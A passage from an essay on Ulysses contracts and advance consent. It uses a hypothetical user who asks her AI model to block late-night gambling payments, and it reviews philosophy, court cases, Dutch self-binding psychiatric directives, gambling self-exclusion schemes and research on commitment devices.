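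Institutions do not always accept this reasoning. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case from a 1982 medical ethics journal about J.S., a psychiatric patient who had consented to a trial of an experimental drug. While unwell, he refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override this refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once J.S. was back on his usual medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. *The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), a Princeton dissertation, defends decisions like the lawyer's. It argues that liberals should protect freedom rather than autonomy, and that children, animals and mentally incompetent adults can all be free. On that view, even a badly impaired refusal deserves protection. But it is hard to see how this protects J.S., who lost the treatment he had chosen and still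 wanted when he was well.

Or Mara may be competent but tempted. She is sober, can state the odds, and would say, if asked, that saving for a flat matters more to her than a night's excitement, but she still wants to bet. Schelling distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood. A traveller who expects to want a late film usually asks for a hotel room with a television. Schelling says that when he knows he will want to watch and wishes he wouldn't, he asks for a room without one, and would pay extra to have the set disconnected. Mara made her rule for a similar reason. Since her refusal is competent, the assistant needs the waiver.

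Finally, she may be competent and have changed her values. Perhaps a friend her age died in those 40 days, and Mara has decided she worries too much about money. She now thinks an exciting night is well worth $1,000, and she would say so at noon as readily as at 1 a.m.

*Binding the Self* (2023) separates temptation from a change of values. It argues that a person has authority to bind herself only insofar as her earlier decision better expresses the values she still holds when the clause takes effect. If Mara is only tempted, her earlier decision expresses her values better than her order to ignore it does, but this is no longer true if her values have changed. Feinberg's waiver has no such limit, so it could bind Mara even then, just as a debt binds a borrower who regrets it.

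It is hard to tell from outside whether Mara is tempted or has changed her mind. In both cases she orders the payment and can give a reason. If she is tempted, she may even persuade herself that she no longer cares about saving, because she wants to bet. Letting her cancel the rule during the day would help to distinguish the two cases.

### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

Philosophers call a clause like Mara's a Ulysses contract, after the Roman name for Odysseus. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story, the answer is fairly easy, because the Sirens' song is deadly and Ulysses will be himself again once the ship has passed.

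Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, begins with a more painful example from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith has to sear the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands why but begs them not to do it, while three sailors hold him down. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he came to doubt what those thanks would prove. If the sailors told him that the other leg needed burning too, he might quickly take them back. People who consider the case in comfort are not impartial either. Schelling remarks that he writes only when he is awake, so he never writes as the self that would rather stay in bed.

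In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people who know they are weak-willed can still act rationally by binding themselves in advance. Schelling reports that Elster also suggested a way to identify the authentic self. Usually one self plans ahead to restrict the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode, and Elster would side with the planner. By this test, Mara's rule should prevail, since she made it to control her nights, and at night she makes no plans to control her days. The result would be less clear if she had also begun scheduling bets at 1 a.m. to go through at noon, before she could reconsider. Planning ahead is weak evidence of authenticity in any case, because a person with an obsession can plan very well. Schelling mentions people with anorexia, who can control what they eat with great determination.

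Schelling doubts that we should look for a true self. He imagines a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. Both wishes may be authentic, as if they came from conjoined twins who share one life but not the pain. If so, we have to decide how to treat two parties fairly, and finding out which is genuine won't help. Schelling admits that in Ahab's case he sides with the Ahab who wants to live, without really weighing the pain against the life.

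Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, offer a different reason to prefer the earlier decision. Competence comes in degrees, so a patient who still passes the usual test when she refuses treatment may be less competent than she was when she signed the contract. They have in mind patients with severe episodic illness who know from past relapses what to expect. Their argument conflicts with Ian Carter's idea of treating competent adults as "opaque". But a patient who signs such a contract has asked others to assess how well she reasons, and they compare her only with her earlier self.

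These arguments cover different situations:

| Reason to follow the earlier choice | Lost capacity | Competent but tempted | Competent, with changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot validly revoke her permission | Yes | No | No |
| She waived the right to revoke it (Feinberg) | Yes, but not needed | Yes | Yes |
| It better expresses values she still holds (*Binding the Self*) | Yes, if she still holds them | Yes | No |
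| She was more competent when she made it (Standing and Lawlor) | Yes | Only if temptation impairs her judgement | No, unless her judgement is also worse |
| It came from the self that plans ahead (Elster) | Yes | Usually | Not if she now makes new plans |

If Mara is too drunk to decide, the assistant may hold the payment under her original rule. If she is sober and tempted, the case for a hold is good with the sentence she added and much weaker without it. If her values have changed, only Feinberg's argument clearly supports the hold, and it assumes that personal sovereignty is self-embracing. In that case, letting her go ahead seems better, because the clause was meant to help her live by her own priorities and no longer does so.

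### When the earlier self will not return

Ulysses and Ahab recover their earlier point of view within hours. A person with advancing dementia will not, so nobody can expect her to thank them later for following the instructions she left.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She opened her mystery novel at a different place each day, kept painting much the same picture, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. She might, for example, get pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

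Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we enjoy for how they feel, such as Margo's sandwiches. Critical interests are in things we believe make a life good as a whole, such as raising children well or keeping one's independence. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, but Dworkin thinks her earlier opinions still determine what would make it go well. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He therefore concludes that doctors should respect the refusal, even though Margo is enjoying herself.

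Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answered him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much about giving their lives a coherent shape as Dworkin supposes, since many take life as it comes. People who sign such documents also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and may fear suffering they never experience. Dresser thinks decisions should depend mainly on the patient's present welfare, and that doctors should therefore give Margo the antibiotics.

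The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia soon lose the ability to have critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that many patients can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan. Someone who values a thing, rather than just wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Jaworska discusses Dr B, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but cared a great deal about helping with a research project. He was committed to the work himself, though he needed other people to organise it. Jaworska thinks carers should follow such present values and do the planning that the patient no longer can.

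For patients like Dr B, Jaworska's argument is stronger than Dworkin's, because their critical interests have not all ended and may have changed. Her argument is weaker for someone who has only passing pleasures. If Margo is such a person, the conflict is between what she once wanted her life to be and the good days she could still have. Mistakenly following her earlier document would also do more harm than delaying a payment, because she would die of a curable illness.

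There is still a point in asking someone what she wants now, even when her earlier instructions are being followed. Lillehammer points out in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case* that we often ask for someone's opinion even when another person will make the final decision. Her answer may slow a procedure down or change how carers carry it out. Unlike Schelling's rival selves, who take turns being in charge, the earlier Margo can no longer add or correct anything.

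### Is a later self another person?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it matters less than we think whether an earlier and a later self are stages in one person's life. On his view, a person's existence over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character. Most of these connections come in degrees, and they usually weaken over the years. When they are weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier or later self almost as if it were somebody else. Parfit thought that a boy who takes up smoking, and so causes great suffering to the man he will be 50 years later, may be acting wrongly and not just unwisely.

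Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, builds a theory of intervention on this idea. In his example, John briefly makes all his decisions by rolling dice in his twenties, and the dice lead him to sign a refusal of resuscitation. He soon gives up the dice but never looks at the document again, and at 50 he collapses at a party. If John's husband rolled dice to decide whether to call an ambulance, nobody would accept the result. Wilkinson thinks the decision of a 25-year-old who shares so little with John at 50 should not count for much more.

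Wilkinson calls his view identity-relative paternalism. It holds that others should prevent a person from doing to a weakly connected future self what they could justifiably prevent her from doing to someone else. The reasons not to cause suffering are as strong when the suffering is 30 years away as when it is a day away. But a person has less self-interested concern for a weakly connected future self, and Wilkinson argues that this weakens the case for deferring to her judgement about that self's suffering.

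The comparison with harm to others also limits intervention. Nobody would force a man to give part of his liver to his dying brother, so Wilkinson would not force surgery on a woman for the sake of her later self. He also accepts the strange consequence that it may be harder to justify blocking a choice that will soon kill someone than one that will disable them for decades, because someone who dies soon has no distant later self to suffer the harm.

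Wilkinson's view supports some interventions that nobody has consented to, but it weakens the case for long-lasting advance consent. If John at 50 is rather like another person, the young John had little authority to sign on his behalf. Wilkinson therefore suggests that old directives should stop being legally binding if nobody has reviewed them. For patients with dementia, he considers treating the earlier self like a close relative. Doctors would usually follow that self's views but could reject clearly harmful ones, such as a refusal of pain relief.

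None of this makes much difference to Mara's $1,000. Her memories, plans and character have hardly changed over 40 days, so she had good standing to make the rule. The Mara who will be short of money tomorrow is also very close to the Mara betting tonight, so Wilkinson has no special reason to stop her. His argument would be more relevant if she were betting her pension at 30. Even then, one may doubt that her later self is enough like a stranger, because Mara at 70 will have lived with the results of her younger self's good decisions as well as the bad ones. Wilkinson replies to a related worry, that the boundary between near and distant selves is vague, by noting that Mill's principle also requires people to weigh degrees of harm.

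### What courts refuse to enforce

Courts hold people to many promises they regret, but are much more reluctant to do so when keeping the promise would involve a person's body or labour.

In *R v JA* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a person cannot consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. A woman had agreed to let her partner choke her until she passed out, and he performed sexual acts on her while she was unconscious. Six of the nine judges held that under Canada's Criminal Code, a person must be conscious throughout sexual activity to consent to it, so that they can withdraw consent at any moment. Justice Fish, dissenting, objected that the ruling took away people's freedom to decide in advance about their own sexual lives and could make it a crime to kiss a sleeping partner.

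The majority not only rejected the waiver but, in sexual matters, in effect rejected step 1 of the argument for permission given in advance. The woman could not refuse while unconscious, so the dispute was about whether advance permission counts at all when a person has no chance to withdraw it. The risk of abuse is a strong reason for such a rule, since an unconscious person cannot say that her partner has gone beyond what she agreed to. Mara, by contrast, is awake, and the clause cannot affect her body.

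Personal service is a milder case. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English case, the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre but accepted a better offer from a rival. The court forbade her to sing for the rival but said it could not make her sing for Lumley. Courts in England and the United States still generally refuse to order people to perform personal services, though they may make someone who breaks such a promise pay compensation. A promise can therefore make it expensive to change one's mind without letting anyone force the promised act. Mill reports that Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted to go further by limiting how long any engagement involving personal services could bind.

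Courts have treated some decisions about parenthood similarly. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce forms that would have let a woman use frozen embryos after a divorce despite her former husband's objection. *Binding Future Selves* (2014), which opens with that case, argues against giving the later self priority. People understand their lives as stories that extend into the future, and the paper counts this as a reason to enforce agreements.

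When Schelling gave his lecture, Americans could not bind themselves to stay at a weight-loss camp. If a guest asked to leave, the staff had to let him go, and he couldn't sue them afterwards for listening to the wrong self. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law but was wary of filling it. The wrong self might act first and bind the other to keep alcohol in the house. A smoker who had promised never to smoke again might learn that he was dying and could harmlessly enjoy a cigarette. Coercion worried Schelling most. Once people can make binding promises about their own conduct, employers, parole boards and spouses can demand them. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to be sterilised.

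Mara's clause avoids some of these dangers because no court has to enforce it, but she could still be coerced into it. If her landlord rented only to tenants whose assistants blocked gambling, the clause would reflect the landlord's wishes more than hers.

### A patient who asks for compulsory care

Psychiatry offers a hard case of binding a person who is still competent when others enforce the agreement. People with borderline personality disorder often have intense, rapidly changing emotions and impulses to harm themselves. In Sweden, some come to emergency units and agree to be admitted only if doctors detain them compulsorily, because they fear they will otherwise leave and act on a suicidal impulse. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) treat these requests as Ulysses contracts and argue that doctors should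 refuse them.

Lundahl and colleagues reject five arguments for agreeing. The first is that brain processes leave patients without free will. But healthy people's choices depend on their brains too, so this would be a reason to detain everyone. The second is that the patient is only being paternalistic towards herself. They reply that the staff will have to lock her in, and perhaps restrain or medicate her, when she has changed her mind and is probably competent. The third is that she lacks competence in a crisis. They cite evidence that most such patients can still reason and decide about treatment, even under great distress.

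Lundahl and colleagues' reply to the fourth argument, that detention protects the patient's authentic self, also applies to Mara. They say a desire is not inauthentic just because it is impulsive or destructive. They suspect that people who call such a desire inauthentic have already judged its consequences to be bad, and are presenting a paternalistic judgement as respect for what the patient "really" wants. *Binding the Self* avoids part of this objection because it asks which values a person still holds, without assuming that the prudent ones are hers. But someone still has to work out what those values are, and in an emergency unit they may have only a few minutes' conversation to go on.

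The remaining, practical argument is that if a doctor lets the patient leave and she dies, the authorities will ask why the doctor did not detain her. Lundahl and colleagues answer that detention may not be safe either. According to British clinical guidance, taking over decisions in a crisis can weaken these patients' limited ability to look after themselves. Some studies also link the use of crisis services to later suicide risk, but this is hard to interpret because people who use those services may already be in greater danger. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a very short detention, for example until the next day, would cause these harms.

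Lundahl and colleagues conclude that doctors should not detain a patient when either her incapacity or the benefit of detention is uncertain, even if she asked for it beforehand. This standard gives advance consent almost no power of its own. If the patient is incapable and detention would help, doctors could justify it without a contract, and if she is competent, the contract does not justify detaining her. A defender of these contracts would object that the patient has a right to decide which risks to run, including the risk that detention won't help her. But this objection is weaker when the person asking is in distress, has had no time to reconsider, and may believe that this is the only way to get care. Lundahl and colleagues take no position on other diagnoses, and they accept that such contracts may suit manic episodes, in which patients lose competence.

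Mara made her rule when she was under no pressure, and a held payment is far less drastic than a locked ward. The immediate benefit is also much more certain, since she will still have the $1,000 at breakfast. It is less certain whether relying on the assistant would help her stop gambling or leave her less able to stop without it.

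## What has happened where people consent in advance to being stopped?

Mara's clause is invented, but psychiatric patients in the Netherlands have been able to write enforceable clauses like it since 2008. In a self-binding directive, a type of psychiatric advance directive, a person consents to future treatment even if they refuse it when the time comes. It suits people with bipolar or psychotic disorders, who may lose decision-making capacity during an episode and regain it afterwards. Very few countries have laws that allow for these directives. The Netherlands revised its law in 2020.

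### How a Dutch directive takes effect

Suppose Anna has bipolar disorder. Before each manic episode she stops sleeping, gives up her medication and spends money she doesn't have. She wants doctors to admit her at that stage even if she objects. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, and Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe what Dutch law requires:

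1. Anna writes the directive in consultation with the professional who treats her. She must be at least 16 and have decision-making capacity.
2. An independent physician assesses her capacity.
3. The directive must state the circumstances that bring it into force, the care she wants, how long clinicians may treat her against her will and when they must stop. It must also name a contact person and say how long the directive itself remains valid.
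4. When those circumstances arise, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge decides whether to authorise compulsory treatment.
5. If Anna wants to change or revoke the directive, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it.

The last two steps establish who decides whether the trigger has occurred and how the person can withdraw, both of which Mara's clause leaves open. Anna cannot cancel the directive by refusing treatment during an episode, but she can cancel it when she is well. She therefore keeps her right to revoke it, but accepts that she can use that right only when she has capacity.

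Dutch clinicians may ordinarily impose treatment only when a patient's disorder threatens serious harm to her or to others, but a self-binding directive lets them act sooner. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), one patient says she never becomes dangerous enough for doctors to admit her under the ordinary rules, so without her directive they would have to leave her to get worse.

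But Scholten and colleagues hold that nobody may override a patient who still has capacity, and Anna may still have it at the first warning signs. The same Dutch patient said that her directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and that it is hard to tell when excitement has become hypomania, a milder form of mania. Clinicians who step in earlier can prevent more harm, but they can be less sure that the patient has lost the capacity to refuse.

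The courts make early treatment even harder, because authorisation can take more than four weeks while an episode can develop within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose case everyone, including the court, agreed was urgent. The authorisation should have come within three days but took longer. Some of these researchers have proposed a faster route, in which the patient's contact person and her psychiatrist apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. This would keep an independent check while still allowing the early treatment that the directive is meant to secure.

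Perhaps because of these delays, hardly anyone in the Netherlands has a self-binding directive. Van Melle and colleagues recruited through psychiatrists at four large institutions and found only seven patients to interview who had one. Many professionals had never heard of the directives. One patient was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years before anyone told her about it.

A German patient can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance but, unlike a Dutch patient, cannot instruct doctors to treat her by force under conditions she has chosen. Doctors must respect her refusal even after a court has committed her to hospital and even if treatment would be good for her. She can revoke her directive without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because little can go wrong if someone drops a refusal and accepts care. Revoking a Dutch directive is riskier,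 because the patient expects her illness to make her reject care.

England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding. A patient can write a document asking for an assessment under the Mental Health Act when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that she needs to be in hospital. Her document is evidence for them to consider and does not authorise anything by itself.

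### What patients think

The largest survey of patients' views comes from Britain. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed answers from 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. When asked whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

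The researchers then looked at the reasons 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 82% were in favour, and 89% of those in favour said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many described a clear switch from one state to another, and some said they become a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain her if necessary, wrote that it "gives back the power to me."

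These figures probably overstate the support. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6% completed it, including both patients and carers. People who like planning ahead may have been more likely to answer. Respondents read that some people think the idea is a good one before answering whether others should respect a person's care plan during an episode even if she no longer agrees with it. The question didn't mention force, so someone could say yes while thinking of a plan to keep her out of hospital. But many respondents knew what compulsory care involves, since about a third of the 565 had been detained under mental health law. The share was higher among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%).

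Sixty-five of the 565 were against the idea. About half raised practical problems, such as a plan going out of date. Two-fifths said their thinking during an episode is still valid, and two-fifths objected on grounds such as respect, autonomy or human rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and added that they had a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoys being manic and gets important things done in that state. This person said the real damage happens during depression, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for a directive that covered mania too. A third had a controlling family and feared what might happen if they signed.

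The last two objections are the most serious because they concern how people come to sign. If directives are voluntary, someone who values her manic periods can choose not to write one, and letting the 77% in favour write theirs takes nothing away from her. She loses that protection if her psychiatrist or family can pressure her into writing one.

In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities called on states to stop using assessments of mental capacity as a basis for taking decisions away from people, and to abolish involuntary treatment. The committee supports advance planning and says the person should decide when a plan takes effect. On that view, Anna could name three sleepless nights as the trigger for her directive, with no capacity assessment. It is less clear that anyone could act on the directive while she was refusing,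 because the committee would probably regard that as involuntary treatment.

Gergel and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the committee, since many of the people it wants to protect ask for the treatment it wants to abolish. A survey cannot show that a practice respects human rights, and a majority cannot waive a minority's rights. But a self-binding directive applies only to the person who wrote it, so a complete ban would override the considered wishes of people like Anna for the sake of others who are free not to sign, unless pressure to sign proved too common to control.

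### What happens when people try to use them

The Dutch interview study is the only one here that included people with enforceable directives. Besides the seven patients, van Melle and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most thought directives gave patients more control, and several said they improved relations with staff. A psychologist described a patient who recovered faster when she received medication early. Before she could request it in a directive, she might appeal against the medication, and the delay could double her stay.

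Some said directives can even prevent compulsory care. A clinician or relative can show the patient what she wrote when she was well, and she may then agree to treatment without anyone having to enforce the directive. In such a case, the directive works much like the reminder Mara's assistant might send.

Most of the failures they described were ordinary. One woman had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but the ward learned of it only when her outpatient team arrived a week later. Another patient's sister, who had seen earlier episodes, warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks the sister was clearly right. A man had written that he wanted a particular drug for psychosis, but the drug treats side effects, not psychosis, so doctors would not rely on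 it. After twenty years he no longer expected psychiatrists to follow what he had written.

For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) questioned 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany. Their answers were hypothetical because German law has no such directives. Patients hoped above all that early admission would spare them shame and guilt over what they do when manic. They were more wary of forced medication than of forced admission. One professional worried that a relative might invoke the directive during a family quarrel. Participants wanted two psychiatrists to assess the patient's capacity, and two professionals and someone close to the patient to check for the warning signs.

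British researchers tested a template for such directives in focus groups with ten patients, three relatives and 19 professionals. According to van Melle and colleagues, these groups and the German participants had similar hopes and fears, including the fear that others would influence what a patient writes. Quenum (2026), in *Whose voice is heard?*, argues that this influence is easy to miss when a clinician helps draft the directive, since published accounts rarely record who decided the final wording.

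Scholten and colleagues compared the three countries and concluded that the people concerned worry mainly about practical matters and have few or no fears that directives will increase coercion. This conclusion does not fit the German interviews well, because every group there worried that a lower threshold for intervening could lead to more coercion. The Dutch participants may also have been unusually favourable to directives, since all seven patients had chosen to have one and three of them worked for mental health services. Nobody interviewed people who had regretted signing a directive or decided against one.

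### Do advance plans reduce compulsory admissions?

Interviews can show what people value about directives, but testing whether directives change what happens to them requires a trial. Researchers have run randomised trials of two related documents. In an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, a patient sets out how she would like to be treated in a crisis. In a joint crisis plan, she agrees these preferences with her clinical team.

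| Trial | People | Follow-up | Compulsory admission or treatment with a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trial of joint crisis plans, England | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| CRIMSON trial of joint crisis plans, England | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Peer-supported advance directives, France | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

The early English trial was promising, but CRIMSON, which was more than three times as large, did not repeat its result. Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013) report in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* that the small difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. A review, *Advance decision-making in mental health*, suggests that clinicians' attitudes explain the different results. In the first trial, a senior nurse known to most of the local teams ran the planning meetings, and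 most clinicians joined in. In CRIMSON, the teams did not know the people running the meetings, and many clinicians took little part. This explanation is plausible, but the reviewers arrived at it after seeing both results, and a small trial can also produce a large effect by chance.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) describes a French trial in people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all had a compulsory admission in the previous year. One group could draft an advance directive with a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness who was trained to support others. Over the next year, 53 of the 196 people in this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 79 of the 198 in the other group. The directive group also reported milder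 symptoms and a greater sense of recovery.

The documents can't have produced all of this. Only 107 people in the directive group completed one, only 29 used it in a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. Even if all 22 directives had prevented a compulsory admission, that would not explain a gap of 26 people between two groups of nearly equal size. Talking through past crises with a peer worker may have helped, whether or not anyone later read the document. Similar numbers of people went into hospital in the two groups, 70 and 79, so part of the benefit may be that more people agreed to go.

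The trials favour advance planning. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five trials in which plans cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%, and *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites another with a 23% reduction. But these trials did not test binding clauses. The French directives had no special legal force, and Quenum notes that French clinicians may depart from them during compulsory care. Like the French directives, the English plans recorded preferences. The trials therefore support asking patients what they want and writing it down, but they do not show whether it helps a patient when others hold her to her earlier consent while she refuses. A self-binding directive that worked as intended might even increase compulsory admissions by bringing them forward.

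Any kind of plan is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (Schwarz, Meier-Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 41 studies of patients' experience, 25 of which found that professionals did not follow the directives. The paper proposes storing directives in electronic records that any hospital can open. Mara's assistant doesn't have this problem, because it holds both her rule and the payment.

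### Gamblers who ban themselves

Unlike Anna, Mara is competent when she changes her mind. Gambling self-exclusion is the longest-running example of people in her position agreeing in advance to be stopped. In Great Britain, every licensed online gambling company must take part in a scheme called GAMSTOP. A gambler signs up once to be banned from all of them for six months, a year or five years, and cannot end the ban early.

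Few of the people who might benefit from self-exclusion sign up for it. In *Review of Self-exclusion from Gambling Venues as an Intervention for Problem Gambling* (2014), the psychologist Sally Gainsbury reported estimates that between 0.6% and 7% of problem gamblers in Canada had excluded themselves. Those who sign up have often already lost a great deal, so self-exclusion tends to be a last resort.

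Many people who ban themselves from casinos find a way round the ban. *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program* (Ladouceur and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 220 people who were excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. Of those who had done so before, 30% said they had stopped gambling completely during the earlier ban, but 36% had gone back to the casino and about half had gambled elsewhere. This group is not typical, since people whose first ban solved the problem had no reason to seek a second. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (Nelson and colleagues, 2010) followed up 113 people who had joined Missouri's self-exclusion scheme four to ten years earlier. Half of those who tried to get into a Missouri casino succeeded at least once. Staff seemed to catch people mainly when they came to collect winnings, so a banned gambler could walk in and lose money without anyone stopping her.

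Online gambling companies can check every customer's name against a self-exclusion register, but only if they belong to the scheme. In 2019, Sweden introduced a national register that lets people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling. Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed Swedish online gamblers for *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), and 38% of those who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway, most often at online casinos.

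Even so, most people in the Missouri study were gambling less and had fewer problems than before they enrolled. It is hard to know how much of this improvement the ban caused. People sign up when things are at their worst, and some would have improved without it. Others started treatment at about the same time. Nobody has randomly assigned gamblers to a lasting ban, and those who relapse are probably harder to find years later. The evidence fits the view that a ban helps by making it harder to gamble, even though a determined gambler can get past it.

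A company that agrees to stop someone may not have to compensate them if it fails to do so. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his telephone bets. Its staff agreed but failed to close his account properly, and he went on to lose about £2 million. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the English courts accepted that the company had taken on a responsibility to exclude him and had not carried it out. But his claim failed because the judges found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers if William Hill had turned him away.

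The reasoning makes self-exclusion nearly impossible to enforce for the people who need it most, because the worse someone's addiction is, the easier it is to show that they would have gambled elsewhere. Mara might get the same answer if her assistant let the $1,000 through by mistake. A company that offers to stop people can also harm them by being unreliable, since a gambler who trusts the ban may not ask her bank or family for help.

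### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Economists have tested financial commitments using control groups. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings total the client had set. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only advantage was the restriction on withdrawals. The bank made exceptions for emergencies the client could document, such as illness or a death in the family.

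Of the clients offered the account, 28% opened it. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. That average includes the majority who declined, so the effect on those who accepted was larger. After two and a half years, however, the remaining difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so a locked account can help people build up savings without changing what they do once they can withdraw the money.

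*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes an account offered to Filipino smokers. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the smokers who were offered the account, 11% accepted. At six months, those who had received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not, and the gap remained in a surprise test at one year.

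That is a good result for an offer that nine in ten people turned down. But about two-thirds of those who accepted failed the test and lost their deposits, which left them still smoking and poorer as well. They had no complaint against the bank, which applied terms they had knowingly agreed to, but a fully voluntary commitment can still be a mistake.

Anett John studied such mistakes in *When Commitment Fails* (2020). She offered poor clients of another Philippine bank a contract to save in regular instalments, and let them choose the penalty they would pay if they stopped. About 27% signed up. The contract raised savings on average, but 55% of those who signed defaulted and paid the penalty, many of them soon after they began. John's best explanation is that they chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

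People who best understood their own weakness were less likely to sign, apparently because they realized the penalty would not stop them. Those who signed and failed knew they had a problem but underestimated it. Advance consent is supposed to draw on self-knowledge, but more than half of those who consented in this experiment did not know themselves well enough.

A client who loses interest in a locked account keeps her money, whereas a client who breaks a penalty contract loses some of it. Mara's clause is a lock, so the clause itself would cost her nothing if it failed. If she had told her assistant to give $200 to charity whenever she tried to place a late bet, the penalties in a bad month could have cost her more than the betting. An assistant that offers such clauses could begin with a lock and a short trial period, and suggest a penalty only after seeing how often the user tried to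 get out of the lock.

### An app limit that anyone can switch off

Most people who want a machine to restrain them have a milder problem, such as spending too long on their phones. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma familiar to designers of tools for these people. If a limit is easy to dismiss, people dismiss it. Stricter tools, such as software that blocks a website with no way round, cut screen time more, but people get frustrated and abandon them.

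Researchers built an Android app with two settings for watching YouTube videos. Explore opened on a page of recommendations and played one video after another. Focus opened on a search box, hid recommendations and didn't play videos automatically. Forty-six Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried each setting for a week. In the third week, they could press a button to switch between the two whenever they liked.

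Although people could turn on the recommendations with a button, they rated the switchable version highest for supporting their personal goals, with a median of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for Focus and 4.3 for Explore. They also felt most in control with it. Many started in Focus, found the video they had come for and only then turned on the recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues think the switchable version worked because people were not tempted as soon as they opened the app.

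The evidence is strongest for the difference between the switchable version and Explore. The difference between the switchable version and Focus was statistically significant for satisfaction, but not for goals or control. Everyone also used the switchable version last, when they knew both settings well. The ordinary YouTube app was still on their phones. The results measure how people felt about their viewing more than whether they watched less. People spent longer in Focus than in Explore, with medians of 145 and 117 minutes a week, and still preferred Focus.

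A setting that anyone can change with one tap is more like a reminder than a consent clause, so nobody has to ask whether earlier consent still stands. That is an advantage when the stakes are an evening of videos. Such a setting would not be enough for Anna, and might not be for Mara at 1 a.m. But if Mara has never tried a weaker measure, her assistant could start by hiding betting offers after 10 p.m., provided she asks it to and can bring them back.

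### Two answers to fraud in Singapore

Singapore has tried to stop people from sending money to criminals both with their consent and without it. Since November 2023, its three big local banks have let customers lock part of their savings. Nobody, including the customer, can move locked money through the bank's app or website. To unlock it, the customer must pass extra checks, such as proving who she is at a branch or a cash machine. Within months, customers had locked several billion Singapore dollars.

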